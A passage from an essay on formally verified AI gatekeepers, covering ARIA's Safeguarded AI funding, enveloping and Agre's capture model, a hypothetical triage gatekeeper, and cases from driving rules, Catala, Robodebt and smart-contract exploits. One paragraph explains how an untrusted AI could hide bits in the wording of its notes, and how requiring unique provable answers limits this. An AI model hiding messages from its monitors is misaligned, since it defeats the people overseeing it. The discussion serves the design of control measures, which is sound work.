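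ARIA no longer expects an agreement soon that would require a gatekeeper for every use of superhuman AI. This makes gatekeepers less likely to spread into unsuitable domains, because such an agreement would have put schools and courts that wanted to use superhuman AI under strong pressure to produce a formal model. A single regulator could still create the same pressure within one country.

### The projects that received money

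The funded projects are a better guide to the intended domains than the lists. In its first call for applications, ARIA (2024) offered £5.4m to ten teams and planned a second phase worth £8.4m. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams won funding, two of them led by Oxford researchers.

One team, SAILS, works on supply chains for medicines and is led by people from the start-up HASH. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of its processes and looked for the most promising uses of the programme's methods. The University of Birmingham's *Safeguarded AI TA3* describes another project, which the university shares with the drug company AstraZeneca, running from January 2025 to November 2027. Medicines are a sensible place to start because regulators and companies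 already keep detailed records of them.

ARIA later dropped the second phase. The first-phase projects will run to their planned end, and ARIA has considered extending a few of them. None of this shows whether an organisation would have put a certified controller into daily use, which is what Dalrymple had hoped to demonstrate.

ARIA has since moved further in the same direction. The May 2026 call offered £20m for three to six teams of builders and one team of attackers to test their work. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, it then gave £22m to eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA then opened the call on a rolling basis, with quarterly reviews, but still for security software. In the May thesis, Ammann left open whether to launch another call for applications in 2027.

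### Cheaper proofs, expensive models

The plan to extend scope depends heavily on AI making formal work easier. That work consists of writing the model and specification and then finding the proof, and AI could make one of these easier much faster than the other.

Proofs used to take a great deal of labor. According to ARIA's call, verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. The teams that ARIA now funds typically have two to four people and six weeks to build and verify each target. A team of four has 24 person-weeks, against about 1,400 for seL4, so it would need to work nearly 60 times faster to verify something comparable in one round. ARIA expects the teams to begin with manageable targets and choose harder ones as the tools improve, and does not promise a result comparable to seL4 in one round.

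The best evidence that proofs are getting easier to produce comes from the benchmark behind the success rates Tegmark reported for AI models that write programs together with proofs. But the benchmark supplied all 12,504 specifications, so even a score of 100% would not show that AI can work out what a hospital or a phone company needs a program to do.

Specifications are hard to get right even for computers. ARIA notes that chip makers typically describe what a processor's instructions do only in prose, over hundreds of pages, and that ambiguities emerge when two versions of a chip behave differently. It also warns that a specification may be incomplete and that a threat model may omit real attacks. Ammann's reading list for the programme includes a March 2026 paper by S. K. Lahiri whose title calls "intent formalization", or turning what people want into a formal statement, a "grand challenge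 for reliable coding". This is likely to be harder in medicine than in software.

The gap also seems likely to last. Dalrymple points out that a proof checker gives an AI reliable feedback that is hard to cheat, so developers can train models on millions of attempts. No program can check whether a specification captures what patients want or whether a model leaves out a cause of harm, so people have to judge that or wait for events to show it. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as proofs become automatic, and the programme is funding tools to help people write and audit them. AI may well help with this too, but ARIA's documents contain no measurement of how much time it saves.

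A calculation with invented figures shows how the difference would affect scope. Suppose that AI cuts the cost of proofs by 99% and the cost of models and specifications by 20%:

| | Model and specification | Proof | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network software | 4 person-years | 16 person-years | 20 | 3.4 |
| School timetable and pupil support | 16 person-years | 4 person-years | 20 | 12.8 |

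The cost of certifying the software falls to about a sixth, while the school's falls by only about a third. Even free proofs would leave the school's cost almost unchanged. If AI develops this way, gatekeepers will spread quickly in domains where proof was the main expense, and slowly where the main expense is finding out how things work.

The SAILS team's 80 interviews are a small example of the second kind of expense. Medicine supply chains are among the better-documented parts of the economy, and the team still had to ask people how the chains work. A school would probably need more interviews, and the answers would vary more between teachers. Its managers might then find it cheaper to make every teacher follow the same procedure, so that one simple model could cover them all.

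## Changing a domain so that a model fits it

People can extend a guarantee by improving the model, widening its bounds, or changing the domain until the model fits. A school does the last of these when its managers make every teacher follow one procedure. Its model of teaching then fits because the teaching is simpler.

The water tank shows how these differ. Suppose the engineers have found the second supply pipe that a builder connected without telling them. They know from its width that it carries at most 90 litres a minute. They can put that figure into the model, measure the flow for a year and perhaps find that it never exceeds 50 litres a minute, or seal the pipe.

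| What the engineers do | Greatest inflow in the model | Worst-case rise in ten minutes | Highest reading at which the valve may open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widen the bound to allow for the pipe's full width | 200 litres a minute | 100 cm | 1.97 m |
| Improve the model by measuring the flow | 160 litres a minute | 80 cm | 2.17 m |
| Change the domain by sealing the pipe | 110 litres a minute | 55 cm | 2.42 m |

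Sealing the pipe takes an afternoon and gives the most useful gatekeeper. But if the pipe drained rainwater from a neighbour's roof, sealing it floods the neighbour's yard, and the engineers' calculation leaves out that damage.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* relies mainly on better models, which Ammann expects AI to help people write, and on wide bounds like those in her DNA screening plan. Other supporters want to change the thing they are modelling. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose building AI systems from the start to provably satisfy human-specified requirements. In a later comment, Omohundro applies similar reasoning to society's infrastructure, including "social mechanisms", which he wants formally modelled and designed so that a specified class of attackers provably cannot break them.

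### Building the surroundings around the machine

A dishwasher cleans plates in a waterproof box, where racks hold each plate within reach of the water from the spray arms. Its makers built it this way because the machine cannot look for a dirty plate, pick it up and feel for grease, as a person at a sink does. The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2011), in *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, calls this *enveloping*, which means adapting an environment to the limits of the machine that works in it. He took the word from robotics, where a robot's envelope is the space it can reach.

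An envelope can simplify a proof as well as a machine's work. If a lock keeps a dishwasher's door shut while the water is hot, an engineer does not need to model how people behave in kitchens to prove that the spray will not scald anyone.

The dishwasher also changes what people do. They scrape the plates, leave out the wooden spoons and buy dishes that survive the detergent. No one forces them to, and someone with delicate old plates can still wash them by hand.

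Floridi writes that enveloping used to be confined to single machines and the insides of factories but now reaches into all of daily life. He calls the trend "robust, cumulative and progressively refining", though his short editorial gives examples but no measurements. He sees a risk that people will have to adjust to their technologies because that is the best, or the only, way to make things work. He hopes people will reject the worst distortions from enveloping and knowingly tolerate others, especially where little is at stake or a better design is on its way.

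### Agre's capture model

Changing a domain to fit a model can mean changing how people work. In *Surveillance and capture* (1994), the computer scientist Philip Agre described how organisations systematically reorganise human activities so that computers can track them in real time. He called this *capture* and contrasted it with surveillance, usually pictured as a hidden watcher. A watcher can observe people without changing how they work, whereas capture divides the work into units that a computer can record.

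Agre's *Changing Places* (2001) describes five stages of capture and uses a library to illustrate several of them. In the *analysis* stage, a systems analyst breaks the activity down into basic elements. For the library, these include readers, books, and actions such as checking a book out, returning it and declaring it missing.

In *articulation*, the analyst writes a grammar that generates every permitted sequence of actions. Agre means a grammar in the mathematical sense, a set of rules that determines which strings of symbols are allowed. For example, let $o$ stand for checking a book out, $r$ for returning it and $m$ for declaring it missing. A simple grammar for one book is

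$$(o\,r)^{*}\,(o\,m)^{?},$$

which means any number of loans that end in a return, and then possibly one that does not. The history $o\,r\,o\,r$ is permitted, but $o\,o$ is not. If Anna passes a library book straight to Ben, no permitted sequence describes what happened.

In *imposition*, the organisation gets people to act in ways that fit the grammar. The library might install a theft detector and post a guard near the door, so that nobody leaves with a book they have not checked out. In *instrumentation*, it adds ways to record each action, such as bar codes and scanners. This can happen at the same time as imposition or much later. In *elaboration*, the organisation finds further uses for the accumulated records, including advice, quality control, marketing and surveillance. Agre says these uses may be good or bad.

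The domain changes at the imposition stage. Before the library installed the detector, the grammar was only a description, and any reader who walked out with an unrecorded book made it false. Afterwards, the library can use its records to prove, for example, that no reader ever has more than ten books on loan. But the proof covers only loans, so the book in Ben's house would still count as Anna's.

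People may hardly notice the change, because capture leaves them many choices. *How platforms shape the parameters of agency* (Carrigan, 2023) quotes Agre as saying that people can still perform endless sequences of actions, provided they build them from the grammar's units and rules. Anna can borrow any book in any order, so she may not feel restricted until she wants to lend one to Ben.

Capture also takes effort. Agre notes that participants may have to fill in forms, swipe cards or use a controlled vocabulary, and that they may resist, work more slowly or use the system superficially. A system that imposes more structure can do more, but recording that structure takes work. His example is software that records why engineers made each design decision. Very detailed records would make the decisions easier to search later, but entering them might slow the design work too much to be worthwhile.

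Agre thinks designers of systems that respond to their surroundings have three "unpalatable" options. They can limit the system to physical facts such as temperature and actions that people already perform through a computer, impose a detailed grammar on everyone involved, or guess what people are doing from rough signs. A gatekeeper's designers cannot rely on guesses unless they can bound the errors, so they are left with a narrow gatekeeper or a changed domain.

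Even a system that guesses can lead to capture. Agre describes a public display that used a camera to watch passers-by and treated a glance at the screen as interest in the topic. Wrong guesses did no harm, but the designers noticed that people wanted clearer cues about how the display worked and which simple behaviours would control it. These people wanted something like a grammar, though nobody had imposed one. This was an informal observation of one system, but it suggests that users as well as managers can want structure.

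### The pressure argument

Agre's systems record what people do. A fail-closed gatekeeper also blocks whatever does not fit its model, so it imposes a grammar on any activity that depends on its approval. This suggests an argument about how gatekeepers could spread:

1. A gatekeeper's approval is valuable because it brings payment, insurance or faster service.
2. The gatekeeper refuses conduct that its model does not cover, or the institution charges more for it.
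3. People change what they do, or what they write down, to get approval.
4. The model then fits the domain better.
5. The institution treats the better fit as a reason to use the gatekeeper more widely, where the same pressure begins again.

Neither Agre nor Floridi wrote about systems that require proofs, so applying their work to gatekeepers is an inference. Critics of guaranteed safe AI do not appear to have made this argument. Ammann sorts the objections she has met into those about whether the method would work and those about whether other methods would be a better use of time. *Seeing Like a Data Structure* (2024) raises a related worry about data in general, borrowed from Scott's work on states.

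*abstraction boundaries and bubbles of legibility*, a post on LessWrong, makes the closest proposal in the debate about formal verification, which is "carefully redesigning parts of the world to be more legible to automated reasoning". AI systems would work inside these regions, away from much of the world's complexity, and the remaining safety problems would arise at well-defined interfaces with the outside. Sealing the tank's extra pipe is a small example. The plan is reasonable if the regions keep their boundaries, but the pressure argument is a warning against this kind of change and implies that some of the regions will grow.

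**Approval is valuable.** Ammann gives a good reason to expect this, which is that a certificate lets people who distrust each other rely on the same fact, for example that a group of computers used no more than an agreed amount of computation to train an AI. They could use a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. This would answer some privacy objections, but the data would still have to fit the model's categories. Approval loses its value if people can get what they want without it, just as someone with delicate plates can wash them by hand instead of using a dishwasher.

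**Unmodelled conduct is refused or costs more.** A gatekeeper restricts only the AI, so a human clerk could still handle unusual cases. But if the clerk is slower or more expensive, people are under pressure to fit the model, and that pressure can grow. Suppose an office of clerks costs £200,000 a year to run, however many cases it handles. With 10,000 cases, each costs £20. If 9,000 of them move to the gated AI, each remaining case costs £200, and the managers will want to close the office. A legal right to opt out would prevent this only if someone also paid to keep the office open.

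**People change their conduct or records.** Some will refuse to change, as Agre expects, and others will change only the records. Suppose a gatekeeper approves a warehouse's shifts only if every worker rests at 10:30 and 15:00. If workers log those times but rest whenever they can, the records will match the model, and a runtime monitor that reads only the log will detect no violation. But the proven claim that nobody works more than four and a half hours without a break will be false. To find this out, someone has to watch the warehouse or ask the workers in confidence.

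After a change to the domain, a model may fit better because people really change what they do, as when the library's readers start checking out their books. But it can also appear to fit better because people have left. Suppose 1,000 people apply for something, and the model describes 800 of them well. If 150 of the other 200 give up and go elsewhere, the share it describes well rises from 80% to about 94%, although nobody has changed and the model is no better. An institution can avoid mistaking this for a better fit by counting the people who leave.

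**The better fit becomes a reason to extend the gatekeeper.** This is the weakest step, because a model's fit to a changed school is not evidence that it would fit a youth club, where nobody has made the same changes. The institution may still extend the gatekeeper, because it has already paid for the model and Ammann expects modelling tools to be reusable. A regulator could stop this by requiring new evidence for each domain and setting an expiry date for each approval.

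Cheaper modelling would reduce the pressure to change a domain, because simplifying the domain would save less money. On the invented figures for the school, a uniform teaching procedure that halved the work of building the model would save 8 person-years before AI made modelling cheaper, but only 6.4 afterwards. But cheaper models and proofs would also make gatekeepers affordable in more places, and which effect would be larger is an open question.

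### A hypothetical triage gatekeeper

In a hypothetical emergency department, an AI decides the order in which doctors see patients. A gatekeeper approves the AI's plan for the next hour only if the gatekeeper can prove that a doctor will see every urgent patient within that hour. The doctors can always see at least 12 patients an hour. The model has two categories of patient, urgent and non-urgent, and non-urgent patients may wait up to four hours.

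One evening, eight of the waiting patients are clearly urgent. Another six are hard to place, including an old man with normal readings whose daughter says he is "not himself". Two of these six are in danger, but nobody knows which two. The hospital can respond in three ways:

- It can widen the bounds by counting all six as urgent. That makes 14 urgent patients, so no plan can pass, and the staff have to plan by hand.
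- It can improve the model by adding an "unclear" category. A senior nurse examines these patients again within half an hour, and a spare doctor joins in if more than four turn out to be urgent. The doctors can see six of the eight clearly urgent patients in the first half hour, and the other two and up to four more in the second, so the plan passes.
- It can change the domain by requiring the triage nurse to choose one of the two categories for every patient. The nurses learn that a long urgent list blocks the plan, so they record the six as non-urgent. The gatekeeper approves a plan for eight urgent patients, and its certificate is valid. The two patients in danger may wait four hours, although the doctors had time to see four more people in the first hour.

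If the hospital takes the last option, both the records and the patients' behavior start to change. Nurses write "confused", which the software accepts, instead of "not himself". Some patients learn that saying "chest pain" gets them seen sooner. After a year, every patient has a category and the doctors have met every certified target. The managers conclude that the model fits and propose using it to decide which ambulances to send first.

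The managers have not checked how many non-urgent patients later needed intensive care, or how many gave up and went home. They could use those figures to judge whether the categories work, but the model contains neither. Hospitals already sort patients into categories without a gatekeeper. But a nurse who is worried about someone can usually walk over and tell a doctor, whereas this gatekeeper acts only on the box that the nurse ticked.

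Adding the "unclear" category would not be expensive, so money alone does not explain why a hospital would insist on two boxes, but security might. To reduce the risk that an untrusted AI will hide messages in its answers, Ammann proposes requiring a proof that an answer is correct and that it is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. If the AI instead writes a note about each patient and can choose from 1,000 acceptable wordings, each note can carry about 10 hidden bits ($\log_2 1000 \approx 10$). A hundred notes a day could carry about 1,000 bits, enough for a short sentence.

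Ammann allows a looser rule that limits the hidden information without removing it. Under either rule, designers who fear hidden messages will prefer tasks with few acceptable answers, so they would have a reason to replace notes with boxes even if they had a perfect model of the notes.

### Accepted and contested envelopes

People have accepted some very large envelopes. Railway companies confined trains to tracks, divided the lines into sections and used signals to keep trains apart. A model of a railway can therefore be much simpler than a model of a road. Ammann lists railways among the existing or near-future uses of guaranteed safe AI. Ports and shipping companies adopted containers of standard sizes, so a crane can lift one without anyone knowing what is inside.

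Three questions help to separate these cases from more contested ones. The answers below are judgements.

| Envelope | Who bears the cost of fitting in? | Can they stay outside? | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher | the owner | yes, by using the sink | easily |
| Railway | the operator, and landowners along the route | travellers can, landowners often could not | slowly and expensively |
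| Container port | ports and shipping companies, and dockers who lose their work | some cargo can, most dockers could not | hardly at all |
| One teaching procedure for a whole school | teachers, and pupils whom it does not suit | only by changing schools | partly, while experienced teachers remain |
| Triage gatekeeper (hypothetical) | patients who are hard to classify | rarely in an emergency | partly, while nurses keep their judgement |

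Railways and container ports are hard to undo, yet most people accept them, so permanence alone does not make an envelope objectionable. It matters more whom the envelope harms and whether they can leave. Dockers had good reason to object to containers even though shoppers benefited. The triage gatekeeper is worse in one respect, because the patients it harms, unlike dockers who lost their jobs, may never find out. Someone who waits four hours will probably blame a busy evening.

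Floridi's tolerance for temporary arrangements depends on people being able to undo them, which becomes harder over time as they lose skills. If the hospital removes the gatekeeper after ten years, it will have nurses who have only ever chosen between two boxes. It could prevent this by running one shift in twenty without the gatekeeper from the beginning. The nurses would keep practising their own judgement, and the hospital could compare patient outcomes on the two kinds of shift.

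## Four cases of social rules written for machines

The triage gatekeeper is invented, so nobody can check how it would affect nurses and patients. But engineers, lawyers and officials have written some real social rules in a form that machines can apply, in driving, family benefits, debt collection and finance. None of these cases is an AI gatekeeper of the kind that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, because none requires an AI to supply a proof before it acts. They are evidence about an earlier step, in which someone replaces a social rule with a formula.

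### Driving: how much distance is careful?

Traffic law sets exact speed limits, but it also requires drivers to take reasonable care without defining it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, turned this duty into Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the driving rules that the LessWrong post on self-driving cars discussed. All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems.

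"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" proposes a model because testing would take too long. By its figures, human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, and society would expect machines to have about one per billion. Demonstrating that would take roughly 30 billion miles of driving, and engineers would have to start again after every change to the software. A simulator would not help much, for the same reason Lucas gave in his objection to economic models. It might match reality for one version of the software and fail for the next, which may do something odd that confuses human drivers.

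RSS formalises five rules of common sense, which include not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly and taking care where the view is limited. The first becomes a formula for the smallest safe distance between two cars in the same lane:

$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B} \right]_+$$

The first three terms are the stopping distance from the pedestrian rule, applied to a rear car with speed $v_r$. The last term is the distance the front car covers before it stops if its speed is $v_f$ and it brakes by at most $B$. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

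Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the response takes 1 second, $a$ is 2 m/s², $b$ is 4 m/s² and $B$ is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 31 m while it responds and reaches 32 m/s, then needs another 128 m to stop. The front car stops in about 56 m. The safe distance is therefore 31 + 128 − 56, or about 103 m.

The proof that this distance is enough is by induction. The cars start at a safe distance. Whenever the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, the rear car has to respond as the formula assumes until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. No collision can happen during or between these episodes, so the rear car never hits the front one. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) contains a machine-checked version of the result for cars in the same lane and describes monitors that compare the model with simulated driving.

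All of this holds only if the front car brakes no harder than $B$. The table shows how much the assumptions matter at 30 m/s, with cars 5 m long.

| Assumptions | Safe distance | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| As above, $B$ = 8 m/s² | 103 m | about 1,000 |
| The front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 114 m | about 910 |
| The front car can stop instantly | 159 m | about 660 |
| $B$ = 8 m/s², but the rear car responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² | 39 m | about 2,450 |

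The 11 m difference is enough to cause a crash at about 34 km/h if the rear car keeps 103 m, the front car brakes at 10 m/s² and the rear car does the least that the rule requires. The values in the last row would let far more cars use the road, but passengers would face harder braking, and a human driver following behind would have less time to react.

The most cautious model would treat every car as able to stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject it because traffic could not flow normally. They call an interpretation of the law sound if it agrees with how people interpret the law, whereas a sound world model leaves out nothing that can happen. RSS deliberately leaves out some possibilities, including a front car with unusually good brakes. The distance proof also assumes that the rear car knows the gap and the speeds, so the researchers treat sensor errors separately.

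Someone therefore has to decide which behaviour a car may ignore. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the values. In April 2022 IEEE, a professional body for engineers, published the standard IEEE 2846. According to IEEE's *WG*, the web page of the working group that wrote it, the standard defines a minimum set of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users, which developers must consider in their safety models. It does not cover errors of perception and prediction. The group's slides, IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), use the example of whether a human driver would expect a pedestrian beside the road to jump sideways into traffic at any moment.

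The standard specifies which assumptions to make, but developers still need numerical values for them. IEEE (2024) recommends ways to choose and validate these values, and Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) used the standard's method to calculate bounds on how other road users move. Measurements of how hard cars usually brake can't determine how rare a braking manoeuvre has to be before a car may ignore it.

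*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) makes a similar point about the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving, which it calls "fundamentally social" because it depends on what a particular society accepts. In a city where drivers routinely cut in 20 m ahead of each other, other cars will fill the gap in front of a car that tries to keep 103 m, and it will have to fall back each time. This will delay its passengers, even though the drivers who cut in may be at fault under RSS.

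The model started from what courts and drivers already regard as careful, but it can also change how people are expected to drive. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there would be no accidents if every road user followed the rules, which gives regulators a reason to want everyone to follow them. *Vision Zero* (2019) moves in that direction with a variant of RSS that brakes automatically for human drivers and whose guarantees hold when everyone complies. If regulators fix $B$ at 8 m/s², a driver who brakes at 10 m/s² for a child in the road might be blamed when the car behind hits them, because that car kept the approved distance.

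### Tax and benefits: a programming language for statutes

A driver's duty of care is vague, but some laws are already nearly algorithms. In *Catala*, Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) present a programming language for such laws, which they call *computational law*. Their examples include tax, pensions, family benefits and fines. They leave out areas of law where someone has to judge what kind of situation has arisen, a task they consider perhaps the greatest challenge for a computer scientist.

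Computational law is still hard to program. Merigoux and colleagues illustrate this with Section 121 of the US tax code, which exempts from tax some of the profit people make from selling their home. The general rule comes first and applies to sellers who owned and lived in the home for at least two of the previous five years. A later paragraph limits the exemption to $250,000. The next raises the limit to $500,000 for some married couples, and another removes the exemption for people who used it in the previous two years.

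Suppose a couple who file their taxes together make a profit of $400,000 from selling their home. If both lived in the home for two years and one of them owned it, up to $500,000 of profit is exempt and they pay no tax. If one of them moved in only a year before the sale, their exemption is instead the sum of what each could claim if unmarried, which is $250,000 for one and nothing for the other, so they pay tax on $150,000.

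Most programming languages make it awkward to write a rule first and its exceptions later, as a statute does. Catala uses a *default logic*, in which a conclusion holds if its conditions are met and no exception applies. The programmer can therefore place each piece of code beside the paragraph of the statute it implements, and a lawyer can compare the two.

Formalising the statutes mainly exposed details missing from their text. Section 121 relies on periods of time and types of tax return without listing them as separate concepts, so a programmer has to declare them before writing any rule. In Catala, the programmer also has to decide how to count "two years". A person who lived in a house for 730 days passes if two years means 730 days, but fails if the period has to include a leap day. The section does not specify which count applies, so the programmer and the lawyer have to find the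 answer elsewhere or supply one.

The French work exposed a different kind of error. Merigoux and colleagues formalised the whole calculation of family benefits, which the government pays to households with dependent children. The rules take up 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders, and the program has about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law. Its results matched those of the official online simulator on the test cases. But when the researchers read the simulator's source code, they found that it applied an income cap to families with one child in France's overseas territories, although Article L755-12 clearly exempts them. The simulator's maintainers corrected the error.

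This is a success for formalisation, as the tests alone had missed the error. But another result should worry anyone who, like Dalrymple, wants domain experts to audit a gatekeeper's model. The researchers showed 18 law students a Catala version of part of Section 121 in which they had deliberately reversed a comparison, writing "at least" where the law required "at most" or the other way round. After a short introduction and a discussion, seven students answered that they could certify that the code matched the law. Only two of the seven had found the error, so the other five were ready to approve a faulty specification. Merigoux and colleagues reasonably consider the result encouraging for people who had never programmed, and they think training would help.

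Catala does not cover the work of establishing the facts. The program can calculate the benefit for a family whose children divide their time between two parents, but a person has to determine how much time the children actually spend with each parent. If a father falsely claims that his daughter lives with him, a proof about the program will still be valid.

In this case the model followed practice, and it had an advantage over a model of traffic. The law itself determines whether a family is entitled to a certain benefit, whereas a safe distance between cars depends on physics and on other drivers. Merigoux and colleagues also considered simplifying the law until ordinary software could handle it. They don't expect this to happen, because political compromises need fine distinctions, so they adapted the programming language to the law instead.

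Legislators had nevertheless done much of the simplifying before programmers got involved. A parliament that pays benefits by age and income has decided not to have caseworkers judge how much help each family needs. The advantage is that families can predict what they will receive, and clerks' prejudices have less influence. If lawmakers draft in a language like Catala, they may also avoid provisions that are hard to code, such as a power to help families in unusual hardship.

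### Welfare: Australia's Robodebt scheme

In 2015 Australia's Department of Human Services began using an automated process, which became known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it suspected it had overpaid as far back as the 2010–11 tax year. The department took a shortcut that changed the rule it was supposed to apply. It paid benefits according to what people earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures gave only their total income for the year.

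The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the process. The software spread a person's annual income evenly across the fortnights of the year and compared the result with the income they had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to prove they had not under-reported, and demanded repayment if they failed to.

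An illustrative claimant earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits in the second half, correctly reporting no income while out of work. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Real income per fortnight | A$2,000 | nothing |
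| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | none claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due after averaging | none claimed | A$50 |

The software would calculate an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$5,850 in all, although the claimant owes nothing. Averaging preserves the correct annual total but loses the information on which the benefit depends.

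The same calculation would be right for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and reported nothing, because that person would have been overpaid A$5,850. The tax office's figure of A$26,000 can't be used to tell the two people apart. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, explained in The Conversation that the method was likely to be wrong for people without standard full-time jobs, particularly students. The academic year and the tax year do not coincide, so a student who graduates and starts a job can have both study and wages in the same tax return.

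A sound overapproximation would have included every income consistent with the annual total. The claimant could have earned anything from nothing to A$26,000 during the 13 fortnights on benefits, and could have owed anything from nothing to the full A$6,500 of benefits. Given the specification "demand only money that the person owes", a fail-closed gatekeeper would have blocked the demand until somebody obtained the payslips. The department instead treated missing evidence as proof of debt.

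A gatekeeper would not have helped if the department had also written its specification. Officials who believed in averaging, or needed the savings, could have defined the debt as the amount that averaging produced, and every demand would then have come with a valid certificate.

The Royal Commission, which reported in July 2023, found the scheme flawed from the outset. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, it concluded that averaging did not calculate income as the Social Security Act requires, that the results were frequently inaccurate, and that the demands caused suffering to people and their dependants. The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* reports that the Royal Commission identified at least three deaths by suicide that appeared to result from debt notices, and that the Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, was confident there had been others.

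The scheme also lost money. According to the news agency AAP, the Royal Commission's report put planned savings at A$4.7bn, actual savings at A$406m and the cost at A$971m, a net loss of A$565m. The government had wrongly recovered more than A$750m from 381,000 people, and even more people received false debts. *Accountability and justice*, which called for the inquiry, gives an estimate of A$1.73bn in debts against about 433,000 people. In 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt based on averaging, according to an overview of the report by APRA (2024), the regulator of Australia's banks and insurers.

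The department responsible for social security policy had advised that using averages in this way was unlawful, but the proposal that went to the Cabinet in March 2015 mentioned neither the advice nor the averaging. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about the government, examined the scheme in 2017 and concluded that it was consistent with the law. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. An independent auditor is therefore a weak safeguard if the agency being audited chooses which documents the auditor sees.

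The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that governments that automate decisions should explain the process in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review, and make the business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also recommended a body to audit such systems and genuine consultation with frontline staff. Publishing the formula would probably have worked well here, because it was short and anyone who had done casual work could have pointed out the mistake.

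It is unclear whether the model followed practice or practice followed the model. The model did not describe how people worked, and people could not change wages they had earned years before. But the department could require payslips from as far back as 2010, and when people couldn't produce them, it treated the model as correct. Each person who gave up and paid also made the records look more accurate, much as workers do in the pressure argument when they log breaks they did not take.

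### Finance: agreements that are programs

A *smart contract* is a program that holds money and pays it out according to its own rules. It runs on a *blockchain*, a shared ledger that many computers maintain, so no single person can easily change what the program does. On Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for such programs, people can use them to lend, trade and raise funds without a bank.

Smart contracts suit formal verification unusually well because a smart contract is itself the activity being modeled, whereas a model of drivers has to describe people who were on the road before the model existed. Even the money in a smart contract is only a ledger entry, so smart contracts are the most complete case of enveloping among the four.

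Uniswap, an automatic exchange, is a simple example. In its second version, each pool holds amounts $x$ and $y$ of two tokens, and a trade must not reduce the product $xy$. Ignoring fees, if a pool holds 1,000 of each token, a trader who puts in 100 of the first can take out at most about 90.9 of the second, because 1,100 × 909.1 is about 1,000,000, the original product. According to BlockEden.xyz (2026), a company that runs blockchain services, verifiers formalised this rule and checked the compiled code of four critical functions against it. At Aave, a large lending system, software checks every code change against formal specifications before it takes effect.

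The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum, showed how a program can depart from what its users want. Its members would vote on projects, and it raised about $150m worth of ether, Ethereum's currency. Its terms stated that the code took precedence over any description of it. In June 2016 an attacker used the code to move about 3.6 million ether, roughly a third of the fund, into an account they controlled.

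In simplified form, the fund paid a departing member first and updated the member's balance afterwards. But on Ethereum a payment can start a program belonging to the recipient, and the attacker's program requested the same payment again before the balance was updated. Suppose the fund owes a member 100 ether. It sends 100, receives another request while the recorded balance is still 100, and sends 100 more. After thirty rounds the member has 3,000 ether, and the fund records a balance of zero.

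The code permitted every step of the attack. An open letter, supposedly from the attacker, argued that the attacker was therefore entitled to the ether. Most of Ethereum's users disagreed, and in July they adopted an altered version of the ledger that returned the ether to the members. A minority kept the old version, which survives as Ethereum Classic. Hart thought courts must settle cases that nobody foresaw. This was such a case, and the users settled it by overriding the program's rules.

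A verifier could have caught the fault if somebody had written down "no member takes out more than their share". The same idea is behind a proposal by the crypto branch of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which Noda (2026) describes in the post *「コードは法なり」から「仕様は法なり」へ* (roughly, "From 'code is law' to 'the specification is law'"). Under the proposal, mathematically defined safety properties would replace whatever the code happens to do as the binding standard.

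The proposal moves the difficulty into writing the specification. On 3 November 2025 an attacker exploited a rounding error worth less than a penny to take about $128m from Balancer, another automatic exchange. Parts of Balancer had undergone formal verification, according to Nethermind's *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness*. According to an analysis on the website of the crypto exchange MEXC, auditors had tested single trades, in which the error looked negligible, but not sequences of hundreds or thousands of trades.

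To see why that matters, suppose a pool can lose one unit to rounding on each trade. The loss is negligible if the pool holds a million units, but if an attacker can first shrink the pool to ten units, it is a tenth of what is left. A verifier could correctly prove that no single trade loses the pool more than one unit, even though a long sequence of trades could empty it. A useful specification would have to limit the loss over every possible sequence. Writing such specifications is a separate skill, and the software company Ethernal warns that a team that writes excellent contracts may still write a thin specification.

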